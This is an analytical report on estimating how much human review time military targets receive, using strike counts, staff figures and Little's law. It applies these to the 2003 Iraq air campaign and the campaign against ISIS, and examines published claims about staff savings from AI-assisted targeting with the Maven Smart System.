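# Estimating human review time per target from reported strike counts and staff numbers

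## How the calculation works and what it measures

Targeting is the military process of choosing what to attack and matching a weapon or other means to it. Armed forces that run large air campaigns often publish how many targets they have struck, sometimes day by day, but they seldom publish how many people reviewed those targets beforehand. The files, the legal advice and the time spent on each case stay secret. Outsiders therefore have to estimate how much human attention a target could have received, usually by dividing the reviewers' total working time by the number of targets.

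The calculation divides staff hours by the number of targets to give the average labour per target. It does not show how long anyone spent on a particular target. The meaning of the average depends on what the review consists of, whose hours are counted and which targets are included. Results marked "own arithmetic" are this report's calculations and do not appear in any source. Inputs marked "assumed" are not based on evidence.

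### From nomination to attack

The United States publishes its targeting procedure in *JP 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for US joint forces. Under this procedure, intelligence staff first nominate a person, object or place for attack and open an electronic folder to hold the intelligence, planning data and legal material on it. Nominations can also start in the Maven Smart System, software that US forces use to combine intelligence feeds, nominate targets and pass them through approval. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, computer-vision models mark possible targets in drone or satellite video with a yellow box, and human analysts remain responsible for checking the label.

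Agencies in the wider US intelligence community can vet a target, which means checking whether the intelligence in its folder describes it correctly. The Joint Chiefs make vetting optional and advise against requesting it for every target, because that would strain the agencies. They want it for targets that are at high risk of being misidentified or that may serve both civilians and the enemy. A validation board or similar body then checks candidate targets against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are orders limiting when forces may attack.

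A specialist called a weaponeer works out which munitions would have the desired effect. Trained and certified staff then estimate the harm that each suitable weapon would do to nearby civilians and their property. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow a decision based on casualty figures alone, and cases above a set threshold go to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

In legal review, a military lawyer advises on whether a proposed attack is lawful, including whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. The Joint Chiefs require a lawyer to be immediately available and urge commanders to consult one at all levels, but they do not require a lawyer to read every file. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, its lawyers help review targets before a mission, and commanders make the decision. In The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military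 targeting machines*, a former American commander says the lawyer sets out the consequences of a strike but does not forbid it.

Israeli practice is firmer on this point, at least according to *Inside IDF Targeting* (2023), an Articles of War piece by the US Army lawyer John Merriam. Planners propose targets, and lawyers from the military's International Law Department review each one. They ask whether it is a military objective, whether the civilian harm may be disproportionate, and whether any other rule of armed conflict restricts the attack. Merriam drew on research that began in 2015 at the Israeli military's invitation, and he said he had no inside knowledge of how it was carrying out strikes in the war that started in October 2023.

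In the American system, the joint force commander approves targets as a list. Commanders of the air, land and sea forces nominate the targets they want struck in a given period, usually a day. Staff merge the nominations into one ranked list, which the joint force commander approves, rejects or changes. The commander may therefore do only a very small part of the work on any single target.

A last check follows the order to attack. The units that will carry out the mission verify coordinates, weapon settings and the notes on civilian harm, while the operations staff watch for changes on the ground. If it becomes apparent that a target is no longer a lawful military objective, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

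The Economist describes how US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, divides the work. The intelligence directorate compiles possible targets, a weaponeer picks munitions, lawyers conduct a review, the plans directorate assembles a war plan, and the operations directorate turns the plan into daily orders. It matters for the calculation that several people in different offices may handle the same target and that each may have other duties.

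### Deliberate targeting, dynamic targeting and the target bank

In deliberate targeting, staff prepare and schedule targets in advance. Dynamic targeting covers targets that staff find, or that change, too late for the scheduled process. An earlier edition of the joint manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication (JP) 3-60*, replaced the 2002 edition's terms, "planned" and "immediate", with these two, so papers from the 2003 invasion of Iraq may contain the older terms.

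Staff normally plan deliberate targeting 72 to 96 hours ahead, according to the U.S. Air Force, but may have to complete a dynamic case in minutes. The Air Force says the steps are the same in substance but differ in timing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standard of diligence in both, but accept that staff may know less about a dynamic target when they attack it. The type of object doesn't determine the category. A building doesn't move, but it may become a target only when a particular person enters it.

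Staff save time on dynamic targets by doing several steps at once, and commanders delegate the authority to attack to whichever control centre has the best view of the situation. Working in parallel shortens the elapsed time but does not necessarily reduce the labour by as much, since six people working together for ten minutes still put in a total of one hour.

Armed forces also keep a target bank, a stored list of targets already prepared for possible attack. US regional commands maintain such databases for their war plans, with folders attached. Israel enlarged its bank after the 34-day war with Hezbollah in 2006, when, according to The Economist, generals complained that it had run out of targets. Later the chief of staff kept a bound copy of Hamas targets and could choose one within minutes of a rocket launch from Gaza. That time covers only the choice of target. Analysts had built the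 file earlier, perhaps much earlier, so a count of that day's staff would not include their work.

### The formula

The calculation uses five quantities:

- V, volume: the targets that enter human review per day.
- S, staff: the people who review targets.
- h, hours: the hours each of them works per day.
- f, review share: the fraction of those hours that goes on review.
- k: the number of people who each look at a given target.

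A staff of S people working h hours a day supplies S × h person-hours. Only the fraction f goes on review, which leaves S × h × f. Spreading that over V targets gives the labour per target, T, the total person-time available for each:

T = S × h × f / V

If k people each look at the target, the average time per reviewer, t, is

t = T / k

In a hypothetical headquarters, 30 reviewers each work 10 hours a day and spend half that time on review, and 300 targets come in each day. The staff supply 30 × 10 × 0.5 = 150 person-hours of review a day. Dividing this by 300 targets gives 30 person-minutes per target. If an analyst, a lawyer and an approving officer all review every target, they have an average of 10 minutes each. The time could also be split unevenly, with the analyst taking 25 minutes and the other two sharing the remaining five.

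Because V is the denominator, a rise in volume cuts T in proportion unless staff or hours also rise. A European general told The Economist that forces were moving from ten targets a day to 300 and hoped to reach 3,000. With the invented staff of 30, those rates would allow 15 person-hours, 30 person-minutes and 3 person-minutes per target (own arithmetic). Software can also raise T by taking over work that used to keep reviewers from reviewing. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the founding director of the Pentagon programme behind Maven, as recalling that before such tools staff spent "like 3 percent" of their time on analysis and the rest on gathering data. If f in the example were 0.03, labour per target would be 1.8 person-minutes (own arithmetic). Cukor's figure is an offhand recollection, and gathering data can itself be part of checking a target, but it shows how much T can depend on f, which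 outsiders almost never see.

V is rarely public either. What a military announces is the number struck, which leaves out targets that reviewers rejected and targets that they approved but nobody attacked. The second group can be large by design. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that a draft list may hold more targets than forces can engage, in which case staff draw a "cut line" at the point where they expect resources to run out. Let N be the number of targets struck per day, p the share of reviewed targets that win approval, and q the share of approved targets that forces go on to attack. Then

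V = N / (p × q)

Suppose the invented headquarters reports 300 targets struck, reviewers reject a fifth of the targets they see, and forces never attack a quarter of the approved targets (all assumed). V is then 300 / (0.8 × 0.75) = 500, and labour per target falls from 30 to 18 person-minutes (own arithmetic). Hitting the same target again without a fresh review causes the opposite error, because the announced total may then exceed the number of files that anyone read.

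The announced total must also be a count of targets. *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by the civilian harm monitor Airwars, distinguishes counts of targets, strikes and munitions. A strike is whatever the reporting military counts as one attack. One strike often involves several munitions, one target may take several strikes, and Airwars finds no agreed ratio for converting one count into another. Some US reports instead count aimpoints, the exact spots that weapons are meant to hit. Aimpoints can need their own review. In a U.S. Air Force example of a target near a school, the target folder may bar attacks on the aimpoints nearest the school or limit the weapons used on them. Dividing labour by aimpoints gives a valid figure for labour per aimpoint, but that figure will be lower than labour per target when targets have more than one aimpoint.

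### Four kinds of time

If all its targets pass, the invented headquarters approves 300 in a day of 1,440 minutes, so the average interval between approvals is 4.8 minutes. An outsider can calculate this interval from the number of targets alone, but it differs from the review time per target because several people work on different targets at once. Spread over 24 hours, 150 person-hours of review amount to 6.25 people reviewing at any moment, and 6.25 × 4.8 minutes gives the 30 person-minutes per target (own arithmetic). Without a staff figure, an outsider cannot use the interval to work out the labour spent on a target or the time any reviewer spent on it.

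Elapsed time (W) runs by the clock from a target's nomination to its approval, waiting included. Working it out takes one more input, the number of targets in process, and a theorem about queues that goes back to a 1961 paper by John Little. In the notation of *Little's Law*, L = λW: in a steady state, the average number of items in a system (L) equals the average rate at which they arrive (λ) multiplied by the average time each spends there (W). For targets the arrival rate is V, so

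W = number in process / V

If 600 targets are in process and 300 arrive per day (both assumed), the average target takes two days to process. Reviewers spend a total of 30 person-minutes on it in that time. Even if they worked one after another, the target would spend about 99 per cent of the two days waiting for a reviewer, a meeting or more intelligence (own arithmetic).

| Quantity | Calculation | Invented example | With twice the reviewers and all else equal |
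|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per target (T) | S × h × f / V | 30 person-minutes | 60 person-minutes |
| Time per reviewer (t) | T / k | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Interval | minutes in a day / approvals per day | 4.8 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| Elapsed time (W) | targets in process / V | 2 days | 2 days |

Little's law suits this use because it requires little knowledge of the process. *A Simpler Proof of L = λW* establishes the relation without assumptions about the pattern of arrivals, spread of service times, number of servers or order of service. *Little's Law* gives the example of a wine cellar whose owner need not drink the oldest bottle first. Target staffs also take files out of order, by priority, so a two-day average may combine urgent files that pass within the hour with others that wait for weeks.

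The number in process and the time must cover the same part of the system. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* distinguishes the number of items in the queue from the total in the queue and in service. If the 600 targets are only those waiting for a lawyer, two days is the average wait for a lawyer, and the whole process from nomination to approval takes longer.

U.S. Air Force figures provide a check on the calculation. Planners issue one order for air operations each day and usually have five at different stages: one under assessment, one in execution and three in preparation. At one new order per day, three in preparation imply a preparation time of 72 hours (own arithmetic). That matches the lower end of the 72 to 96 hours that the Air Force gives for developing an order.

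People who describe targeting often switch between labour time and elapsed time. A former NATO general told The Economist that work which once took dozens of people tens of hours could be "boiled down to two minutes". The earlier figure gives a rough idea of labour because it includes both people and hours. The two minutes are elapsed time with no number of people attached, and could refer to the software's running time alone.

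### What the division takes for granted

T is a fair average for a campaign only if targets arrive at a steady rate, the staff figure covers the right people, every target goes through review, each takes about the same effort, and reviewers do the work within the period the count covers. If one of these conditions fails, the size of the error in T varies from case to case.

The assumption of steady flow is the easiest to test, because some militaries publish daily figures. Israel announced that it had hit 1,600 Hezbollah targets in Lebanon in the first 24 hours of its escalation in September 2024, and 280 on a day later that week, according to Airwars. By the ceasefire two months later, the announced total was 12,500. If Israel hit all of those within about 60 days, the mean was about 208 a day. The invented staff of 30 would have had 43 person-minutes per target at the mean rate, 32 on the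 day of 280 targets and under 6 on the first day (own arithmetic). A campaign average can therefore be much higher than the time reviewers had per target on the busiest days. Little's law also assumes a steady state, so applying it to that first day alone would be misleading.

Some of the staff who should be counted may work outside the campaign's headquarters. During Operation Odyssey Dawn, the American part of the 2011 intervention in Libya, a separate Air Force targeting centre developed about 75 per cent of the targets and did roughly three-quarters of the collateral damage work, according to remarks by Major General Margaret Woodward reprinted by the U.S. Air Force. Counting only the headquarters staff would have missed most of the people who built the target files. If each file had taken equal labour, the total labour for that step would have been four times the headquarters' share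 (own arithmetic). Staff numbers also change during a war. Articles of War reports that Israel's legal department adds experts, including reservists, when fighting starts, so a peacetime headcount understates S.

Not every review step applies to every target. The Economist reports that humans approve each target in both the American and Israeli forces, except in extreme circumstances such as air defence against a large number of incoming projectiles. Vetting, a separate step, is optional in the American forces. If the staff in the invented example spent all their review time on 200 of the 300 targets, those would get 45 person-minutes each and the other 100 would get none, but T would still be 30 (own arithmetic).

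Effort per target varies even when nobody skips a case. A power station that serves both an airbase and a city is harder to review than an isolated radar, and the U.S. Air Force notes that such a target may need approval at a higher level. Dynamic targets tend to receive less effort. If 60 of the 300 targets are dynamic and receive 10 person-minutes each (assumed), the 240 deliberate ones receive 35 each (own arithmetic). Where a military publishes separate counts for the two kinds, it makes sense to calculate T for each.

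The last assumption fails wherever forces draw on a target bank. If strikes in the opening days of a war use up targets prepared over the preceding months, dividing the labour in those days by the number of strikes understates the total work behind each target. Stored targets can also go out of date. An Israeli analyst told The Economist that strikes in Gaza had often killed civilians because Hamas had left a building and families had moved in, and that the military did not recheck its stored targets often enough. For banked targets, it is therefore worth estimating the labour spent on the original file separately from the labour spent confirming it shortly before the attack.

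When the inputs are this uncertain, an upper limit is often easier to defend than a central estimate. Counting all staff who could have taken part, wherever they sat, and treating all their working hours as review time (f = 1) gives the largest value T could have had in the period, provided V is correct. For the invented headquarters, the limit is 30 × 10 / 300, or one person-hour per target (own arithmetic). If the number struck replaces V, the result is still an upper limit as long as at least that many targets entered review. Repeated strikes on one target, or heavy use of a target bank, can break that condition. A low limit rules out long review during the period, but a high limit doesn't show how much of the available time reviewers used. Whether longer review would have been better is a separate question.

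## Iraq 2003: what the figure of 2,000 targeting staff can support

The US Air Force published a count of what the coalition attacked from the air during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the size of the headquarters staff that ran the air campaign. According to a later claim about AI-assisted targeting, 20 soldiers using the Maven Smart System matched a targeting cell from that invasion with more than 2,000 staff. The published counts help establish which staff the figure of 2,000 could refer to and how much time per target it implies.

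### The Air Force's own count

The coalition's air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, had his staff compile the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a 16-page list of figures dated 30 April. It covers exactly 720 hours (30 days), from 19 March to 18 April. The heavy bombing was shorter, since large-scale air strikes began on the evening of 21 March and major operations ended on 14 April. Moseley's staff called the list an initial report, and where they could not establish an actual number, they used the best one from the most credible source.

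They counted aimpoints, which the Air Force calls "desired mean points of impact":

| Purpose of the attack | Aimpoints struck | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kill-box interdiction and close air support | 15,592 | 78.4% |
| Suppressing the Iraqi government's ability to command and govern | 1,799 | 9.0% |
| Control of the air | 1,441 | 7.2% |
| Suppressing missiles and other means of delivering weapons of mass destruction | 832 | 4.2% |
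| Fixed targets attacked in support of ground forces | 234 | 1.2% |
| Total | 19,898 | 100% |

That is about 663 aimpoints a day (own arithmetic). The largest category covers close air support and kill boxes. In close air support, aircraft attack enemy forces near friendly troops. A kill box is a marked-off area in which aircrews look for targets and attack them with little further coordination. Crews or ground controllers may choose these aimpoints during the flight, in which case the headquarters staff may have spent no time on them individually. Without this category, 4,306 aimpoints remain (own arithmetic).

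The Air Force also counted 30,542 aimpoints nominated by commanders, more than half of them from the ground forces, and 25,240 on the ranked list of approved targets. These figures imply an approval share of about 83 per cent (own arithmetic), but they are not fully consistent. The nominations listed by command add up to 31,795, and the ranked list has more aimpoints for suppressing missiles (1,840) than commanders nominated for that purpose (1,515).

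For three of the purposes (control of the air, the Iraqi government, and missiles), figures are available for each stage from nomination to attack. Commanders nominated 8,671 aimpoints, 8,523 went onto the list, and forces struck 4,072, or 48 per cent of those listed (own arithmetic). Reviewers of these categories may therefore have handled about two aimpoints for each one struck. The ratio would be lower if staff relisted some unattacked aimpoints on later days.

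Moseley's staff counted the most urgent cases in missions. They recorded 156 against time-sensitive targets, a label they reserved for Iraqi leaders (50 missions), weapons of mass destruction (102) and terrorists (4). Another 686 missions were against "dynamic targets", meaning highly mobile or otherwise important targets that commanders attacked by redirecting aircraft already in the air. The doctrinal definition of dynamic targeting is broader and could also include many of the kill-box attacks.

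Within three months, other publications had confused these missions with targets or aircraft. *The Gulf War II Air Campaign, by the Numbers* (Dudney, 2003), a summary for Air Force Magazine, reported the missions as 156 time-sensitive and 686 dynamic targets attacked, and called the aimpoints "some 20,000 individual strikes". Government Executive's *Air Force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* described the 686 as aircraft whose missions changed. The Air Force did not report how many targets the 842 missions involved, or how many of the 19,898 aimpoints they accounted for.

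### Whom the 2,000 includes

The comparison with Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It examines how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters for rapid deployments, helped to develop Maven. Probasco writes that the corps showed it could match the performance of the 2003 war's "time-critical targeting cell", widely viewed as the most efficient in US military history. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, whereas the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

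Probasco attached no footnote to this claim. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) puts it more strongly, stating that 20 people in 2022 accomplished targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. It repeats the comparison several times, and the three notes that support it all lead back to the 2024 brief. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* also relied on that brief but changed the wording slightly, saying that the 2003 cell "used" more than 2,000 staffers. Neither publication adds evidence about who the 2,000 were.

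The closest match in the Air Force's count is the staff of the Combined Air Operations Center at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. It had 672 people before the war and 1,966 on 21 March, about 43 per cent of whom had formal training for such a centre. If the time-critical cell was part of this centre, it can't have had more than 2,000 members of its own, because the whole centre had fewer. Probasco's figure most likely refers to the whole centre, whose work the cell could draw on. The phrase "benefitted from" allows that reading, but it is an inference, because the figure has no footnote. The figure could also include people elsewhere who supported the cell.

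The centre's staff did much besides reviewing targets. The campaign involved 41,404 flights, of which Dudney's breakdown attributes 20,733 to fighters and bombers. The rest, about half (own arithmetic), were for refuelling, transport, surveillance, rescue and other tasks. The U.S. Air Force estimated that its planners also managed 1,200 airspace control measures a day, such as flight corridors and restricted areas. These figures don't show how many people worked on targets, but they make a review share (f) of 1 implausible for the centre as a whole.

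The 20 soldiers probably achieved their result in an exercise. Probasco makes the comparison in her account of Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the corps practised finding targets, filtering out those that were not lawful and valid, ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units. The exercises began with simulations and progressed to live fire against practice targets. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a US advocacy group, also places the result in "recent exercises". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite no operation in which 20 people did the work, though they write that the corps "deployed" Maven, which could suggest combat.

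Probasco does not define the performance that the corps matched. It could have been the number of targets per day, the time from finding a target to firing at it, accuracy, or some combination of these. The 842 missions of 2003 come to about 28 a day, or a little over one an hour (own arithmetic), far below the thousand decisions an hour that Army leaders hope to reach with Maven. A small cell could plausibly match the 2003 pace in an exercise, but it would be harder to sustain for a month with real civilians near the targets.

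### Dividing the hours

If all 2,000 people had worked 12 hours a day for 30 days and spent all that time on targets, they would have supplied 720,000 person-hours. A staff of 20 on the same terms would have supplied 7,200. The table divides each total by each of five Air Force counts, and all the results are this report's own arithmetic.

| What the division counts | Number | Labour with 2,000 staff | Labour with 20 staff |
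|---|---|---|---|
| Time-sensitive missions only | 156 | 4,615 person-hours | 46 person-hours |
| Time-sensitive and dynamic missions | 842 | 855 person-hours | 8.6 person-hours |
| Aimpoints struck outside kill boxes and close air support | 4,306 | 167 person-hours | 1.7 person-hours |
| All aimpoints struck | 19,898 | 36 person-hours | 22 person-minutes |
| Aimpoints nominated | 30,542 | 24 person-hours | 14 person-minutes |

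The estimate depends on which of the Air Force's numbers is used as the count of targets. Treating each of the 842 missions as one target, as Dudney did, gives 855 person-hours per target. Counting each of the "some 20,000 individual strikes" (the aimpoints struck) as a target instead gives 36, a roughly 24-fold reduction with the same staff and working day.

Which estimate to use should depend on who the 2,000 were. If they were the whole staff of the air operations centre, their hours should be divided by everything the centre handled, and the closest available estimates are 36 person-hours per aimpoint struck or 24 per aimpoint nominated. Even these overstate the time spent on targeting, since much of the staff's time went on tankers, airspace and other work. The figure of 855 person-hours comes from dividing the whole centre's labour by a small part of its output. It is an upper limit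 on the time the centre could have spent on each mission during those 30 days, and the actual time was probably far lower.

A realistic estimate for the urgent missions requires the size of the time-critical cell, which the Air Force did not include in its count. If the cell had 50 members (assumed), each mission would have taken about 21 person-hours. The corps' 20 soldiers would then represent a 2.5-fold reduction in staff instead of a 100-fold one (own arithmetic). A larger cell would bring both results closer to the published claim, but they would match it only if the cell were as large as the entire centre.

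Using 1,966 instead of 2,000 changes the results by less than 2 per cent. The date matters more, because the Air Force gave the staff number for 21 March, when the large-scale strikes began, not an average for the 30 days. If the staff had stayed at its pre-war level of 672 throughout, the labour per aimpoint struck would be about 12 person-hours (own arithmetic). Work on target files before 19 March, or by analysts outside the centre, would add to any of these results.

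The column for 20 staff is hypothetical, since no team of that size ran the 2003 air campaign. It also leaves out people who helped the corps' cell. Probasco reports that during the exercises, engineers from software companies worked beside the soldiers, taught them to use Maven and collected their complaints about it. If the 2003 figure includes everyone whose work supported the cell, the later figure should too.

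### A hundredfold saving and a tenfold one

Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the XVIII Airborne Corps, gives a much smaller ratio. The Economist reports that on a podcast he cited a classified study of software by Palantir, which supplies Maven's user interface and workflow tools. He said the study had shown that military staff could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower. He added that this would have improved since.

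The two ratios seem to describe different tasks. The study cited by O'Callaghan concerned planning an entire large operation, which would include many jobs that software helps with only a little. Probasco's claim concerns urgent targets, where much of the work is gathering data, passing requests between offices and waiting for permission. Software could in principle save more on the second task. Improvement over time could also explain some of the gap, although The Economist gives no date for the study. If the tenfold ratio applied to the 2,000 staff, 200 people would remain, with 86 person-hours for each of the 842 missions, or 3.6 for each aimpoint struck (own arithmetic).

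The weapons also differed, as the air operations centre planned attacks by aircraft in 2003, whereas the corps developed Maven mainly for artillery and missiles. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the air process as significantly more complex. Besides choosing weapons, planners must find suitable aircraft and qualified crews, then arrange escorts, refuelling, radio frequencies and rescue cover. Only a few aircraft stand ready for targets that emerge too late for the usual 72-hour cycle. One of the two researchers saw General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, repeatedly become frustrated by the delay.

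They present managing this whole air process with software as a future application, and note that the solutions they propose do not yet exist. This seriously weakens their hundredfold comparison, because if the 2,000 were the staff of the air operations centre, many of them were doing work that the 20 soldiers did not do and that the software could not yet do.

The two ratios are also not independent confirmation of a large saving. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, describes O'Callaghan as one of Maven's key architects. Probasco thanks him for multiple interviews and the corps for sharing data from the system. O'Callaghan and the corps know the work well but have reasons to present it favourably, and outsiders can't check a classified study. A third ratio, the tenfold increase in daily targets that CSIS attributes to Maven in the 2026 war with Iran, refers to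 output and involves no staff figure.

### Lawyers and civilian-harm estimates

The public count includes much less about legal review. The U.S. Air Force lists 80 legal personnel among the 54,955 people it sent to the war. This figure covers legal staff of every kind, who would also have handled matters such as discipline, contracts and claims. The Air Force was supporting 27 bases, so only some of the 80 are likely to have worked at the air operations centre.

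Even so, the figure allows an upper limit on this group's review time. If all 80 worked 12-hour days for 30 days and only reviewed targets (assumed), they would have had 34 person-hours for each of the 842 missions, or 87 person-minutes for each aimpoint struck. If only ten of them advised on targets (also assumed), the averages fall to 4.3 person-hours and 11 person-minutes (own arithmetic). Lawyers from the other US services, Central Command and the allied forces would add to this time, but the Air Force did not count them. Kill-box attacks make the average per aimpoint especially doubtful, since a lawyer may have advised on the rules for an area without seeing the individual targets in it.

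Moseley's staff did not report how many civilian-harm estimates were made, how many cases went to a higher authority because of expected casualties, or how many civilians died. Government Executive noted that they did not assess the accuracy of the bombs either. They recorded 19,948 guided and 9,251 unguided munitions, about three munitions for every two aimpoints. Civilian-harm estimates rely on data relating weapons to aimpoints, which was "not yet available".

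## Iraq and Syria from 2014: strike counts without staff counts

In August 2014 the United States began bombing the Islamic State (ISIS), an armed group that had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria. The US-led coalition called its campaign Operation Inherent Resolve and reported its strikes in regular press releases. These releases count strikes rather than aimpoints, the unit used in the 2003 count, and the few public staff figures cover only parts of the approval process.

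### What the coalition counted as a strike

*January 19* (2018), a release from US Central Command (CENTCOM), defines a strike as "one or more kinetic engagements that occur in roughly the same geographic location" (attacks with weapons) and that produce a single, sometimes cumulative, effect. One aircraft dropping one bomb on a lone vehicle counts as one strike, as do several aircraft dropping dozens of weapons on a compound of buildings and weapon systems, if together they make the compound harder or impossible to use.

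The release covers one week, in which the coalition carried out 63 strikes consisting of 102 engagements. It lists 107 ISIS units, buildings, vehicles and other objects that the strikes hit, or 1.7 per strike (own arithmetic). In an earlier release, Air University's *Military Strikes Continue Against ISIL in Syria, Iraq*, the ratio is far higher for three strikes near Mosul, which account for 57 listed items (own arithmetic), including seven front-end loaders, four boats and 32 damaged supply routes. A reviewer might have treated the 32 routes as one target or as 32, and the release doesn't indicate which. CENTCOM adds that the coalition does not report how many munitions each strike used or how many points they hit.

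The published strike counts included attacks by aircraft and rocket artillery, and some attacks by other artillery on planned targets. They did not include artillery fire that answered enemy guns or supported advancing troops (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2017). Decisions to fire in those situations are often among the most urgent, so the counts may leave out many of the cases in which reviewers had the least time.

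### Daily rates in different units

*The Air War Against the Islamic State* (Tarini, Haberman and Zeman, 2021) gives the fullest public totals, with nearly 33,000 strikes over the whole campaign of roughly four and a half years. The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, prepared this history for the Air Force. Airwars adds a count of targets for the first six months and a count of munitions for the busiest days of the battles for Mosul and Raqqa, the two cities that served as ISIS capitals. The daily rates below, except the last, were calculated for this report and take the first ten months as 300 days.

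| What the count covers | Period | Total | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets, as the US announced them | First six months | Just over 3,000 | 16 |
| Targets, in RAND's data | First ten months | 7,643 | 25 |
| Strikes | First ten months | 4,084 | 14 |
| Weapons released | First ten months | 15,248 | 51 |
| Strikes | Whole campaign | Nearly 33,000 | 20 |
| Munitions | Busiest days | – | Up to 500 |

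The figure of 16 a day counts targets and the figure of 500 a day counts munitions, so the thirtyfold difference between them doesn't measure growth in workload. In RAND's data for the first ten months, the coalition released about two weapons per target and 3.7 per strike. At those ratios, 500 munitions would mean 250 targets or about 134 strikes (own arithmetic). The ratios may not hold for Mosul and Raqqa, where the fighting was different. They also combine weapons data from the US air command with strike data from the coalition's task force.

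The two counts of targets probably define a target differently. To get from about 3,000 targets after six months to 7,643 after ten, the coalition would have had to hit nearly 39 a day in the last four months (own arithmetic), more than twice its earlier rate. But Tarini and colleagues write that the air war lost momentum in those months.

RAND's text describes the 4,084 strikes as additional to the 1,377 of 2014, but its average of 408 a month is right only if 4,084 is the total for all ten months. The text also puts the number of weapons released in 2014 at 1,889, but the monthly figures in RAND's table add up to 5,886. The table is probably right, since the monthly average in the text agrees with it.

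### Staff and authority

Most air strikes went through strike cells, command posts behind the front line that gathered and checked information on each target, chose weapons and coordinated aircraft with local ground forces. Their staff included controllers trained to guide aircraft onto targets. Until late December 2016 the coalition barred these controllers and the commanders who approved strikes from the battlefield, so they watched the fighting on video from drones.

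According to Tarini and colleagues, the cells in Baghdad and Erbil had about 50 people, though it is unclear from the wording whether that means each cell or both together. The smaller cells that special forces ran for operations in Syria worked around the clock with 20 people. These numbers come from a 2020 interview with one Air Force officer and are not broken down by job.

Other people prepared the targets that staff scheduled in advance. The U.S. Army's *Fires Team brings coalition together for Operation Inherent Resolve* describes one such group of soldiers, who took intelligence on a possible target, built a file and briefed it to Major General Joseph Martin, the commander of the coalition's land forces. If he approved the target, they notified the strike cell in Baghdad or Erbil. From 2015, analysts in intelligence organisations across the US Defense Department also contributed to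 target files. In autumn 2017 the Air Force filled 109 posts on the task force's staff to strengthen its influence over surveillance, targeting and fires. Many posts meant for its officers had previously been empty.

Under the American doctrine of having a lawyer immediately available, the lawyer could sit in the strike cell, work at a higher headquarters or join by telephone. The figures of 50 and 20 don't show how many of the staff were lawyers, if any, so they can't be used to estimate legal review time.

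The power to approve a strike is better documented, and it moved down the ranks. General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, approved the first strikes in August 2014. After that, only Lieutenant General James Terry, who led the task force, could approve them until the autumn, when the power passed to the one-star generals in charge of the strike cells. If a strike might kill even one civilian, someone more senior had to decide. In Iraq, an Iraqi or Kurdish official also had to agree.

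Late in 2016 the coalition issued Tactical Directive 1, which allowed commanders advising local forces to approve strikes themselves if their units could guide the weapons. But Tarini and colleagues found that the strike cells still approved the vast majority of air strikes, because they were usually faster. In Mosul, ground commanders used their new power freely for artillery fire against ISIS guns. The coalition did not count this fire as strikes.

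### A range without a defensible middle

These fragments allow only a poor estimate of labour per target (T). The low staff figure assumes that the cells in Baghdad and Erbil had 50 people between them. The high figure, 229, assumes 50 people in each, plus one special-forces cell of 20 and the 109 Air Force posts. The table assumes 12-hour days spent entirely on review (f = 1). Its last row assumes 250 targets on a peak day, based on the ratio of two weapons per target. All the results are this report's own calculations.

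| Targets per day | Labour with 50 staff | Labour with 229 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 38 person-hours | 172 person-hours |
| 25 | 24 person-hours | 110 person-hours |
| 250 (assumed) | 2.4 person-hours | 11 person-hours |

No defensible central estimate exists. The high figure combines posts that the Air Force filled in autumn 2017 with target counts from 2014 and 2015. It can't serve as an upper limit because it still omits the analysts elsewhere, the land forces' targeting staff and the air operations centre. Even the low figure could overstate review time, because strike cells also tracked friendly troops and kept aircraft and artillery out of each other's way. Assuming that review took a tenth of their time, the low figure would fall from 24 person-hours to 2.4.

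The number of targets that reviewers rejected is also missing. In the first ten months, aircraft returned from 74 per cent of their attack missions without releasing a weapon. Some crews had asked for permission and not received it, while others had found nothing to attack, so this percentage can't be used to work out the share of proposed targets that reviewers approved (p).

### Average labour and the time available in an urgent case

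When Lieutenant General Charles Brown took over the US air command for the region in June 2015, he found that well over 90 per cent of the campaign's air strikes were dynamic. Scheduled targets typically took three to six weeks to prepare, and staff usually had to collect a set number of hours of uninterrupted video before an attack. A mean across both kinds of target describes neither well. For example, if nine dynamic targets receive one person-hour each and one scheduled target receives 101, the mean is 11 person-hours (own arithmetic, all inputs assumed).

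Troops under fire need help within a certain time, however many people work in the headquarters. Brown's predecessor, John Hesterman, said that authorising strikes at Kobani, a Syrian town on the Turkish border that ISIS besieged in late 2014, took an average "measured in minutes, not hours, or even halves of hours". ISIS fighters had massed there, a clear front line separated them from the Kurdish defenders, and no host government had to approve the strikes. Pilots reported that approval of dynamic strikes elsewhere routinely took more than 30 minutes and sometimes hours.

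The coalition carried out 887 strikes at Kobani from October 2014 to January 2015, about 7.2 a day. A cell of 20 people working 12 hours each (assumed for Kobani) would have supplied an average of 33 person-hours per strike. That still looks generous, but only half the cell would have been on shift at any moment. If all ten worked only on a single authorisation for ten minutes (also assumed), they would have spent 100 person-minutes on it, or 5 per cent of the average (own arithmetic). Doubling the staff would double the average without giving the approving officer any more time, although the extra people could do more checks in parallel.

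Special-forces controllers watched three or four video feeds from drones circling over Kobani, so they may already have been familiar with a building or street before anyone asked to bomb it, even when the authorisation itself was short. T should include that earlier watching, but the minutes that Hesterman described do not. A cell that had been watching another part of the town would have had only those minutes to review the target.

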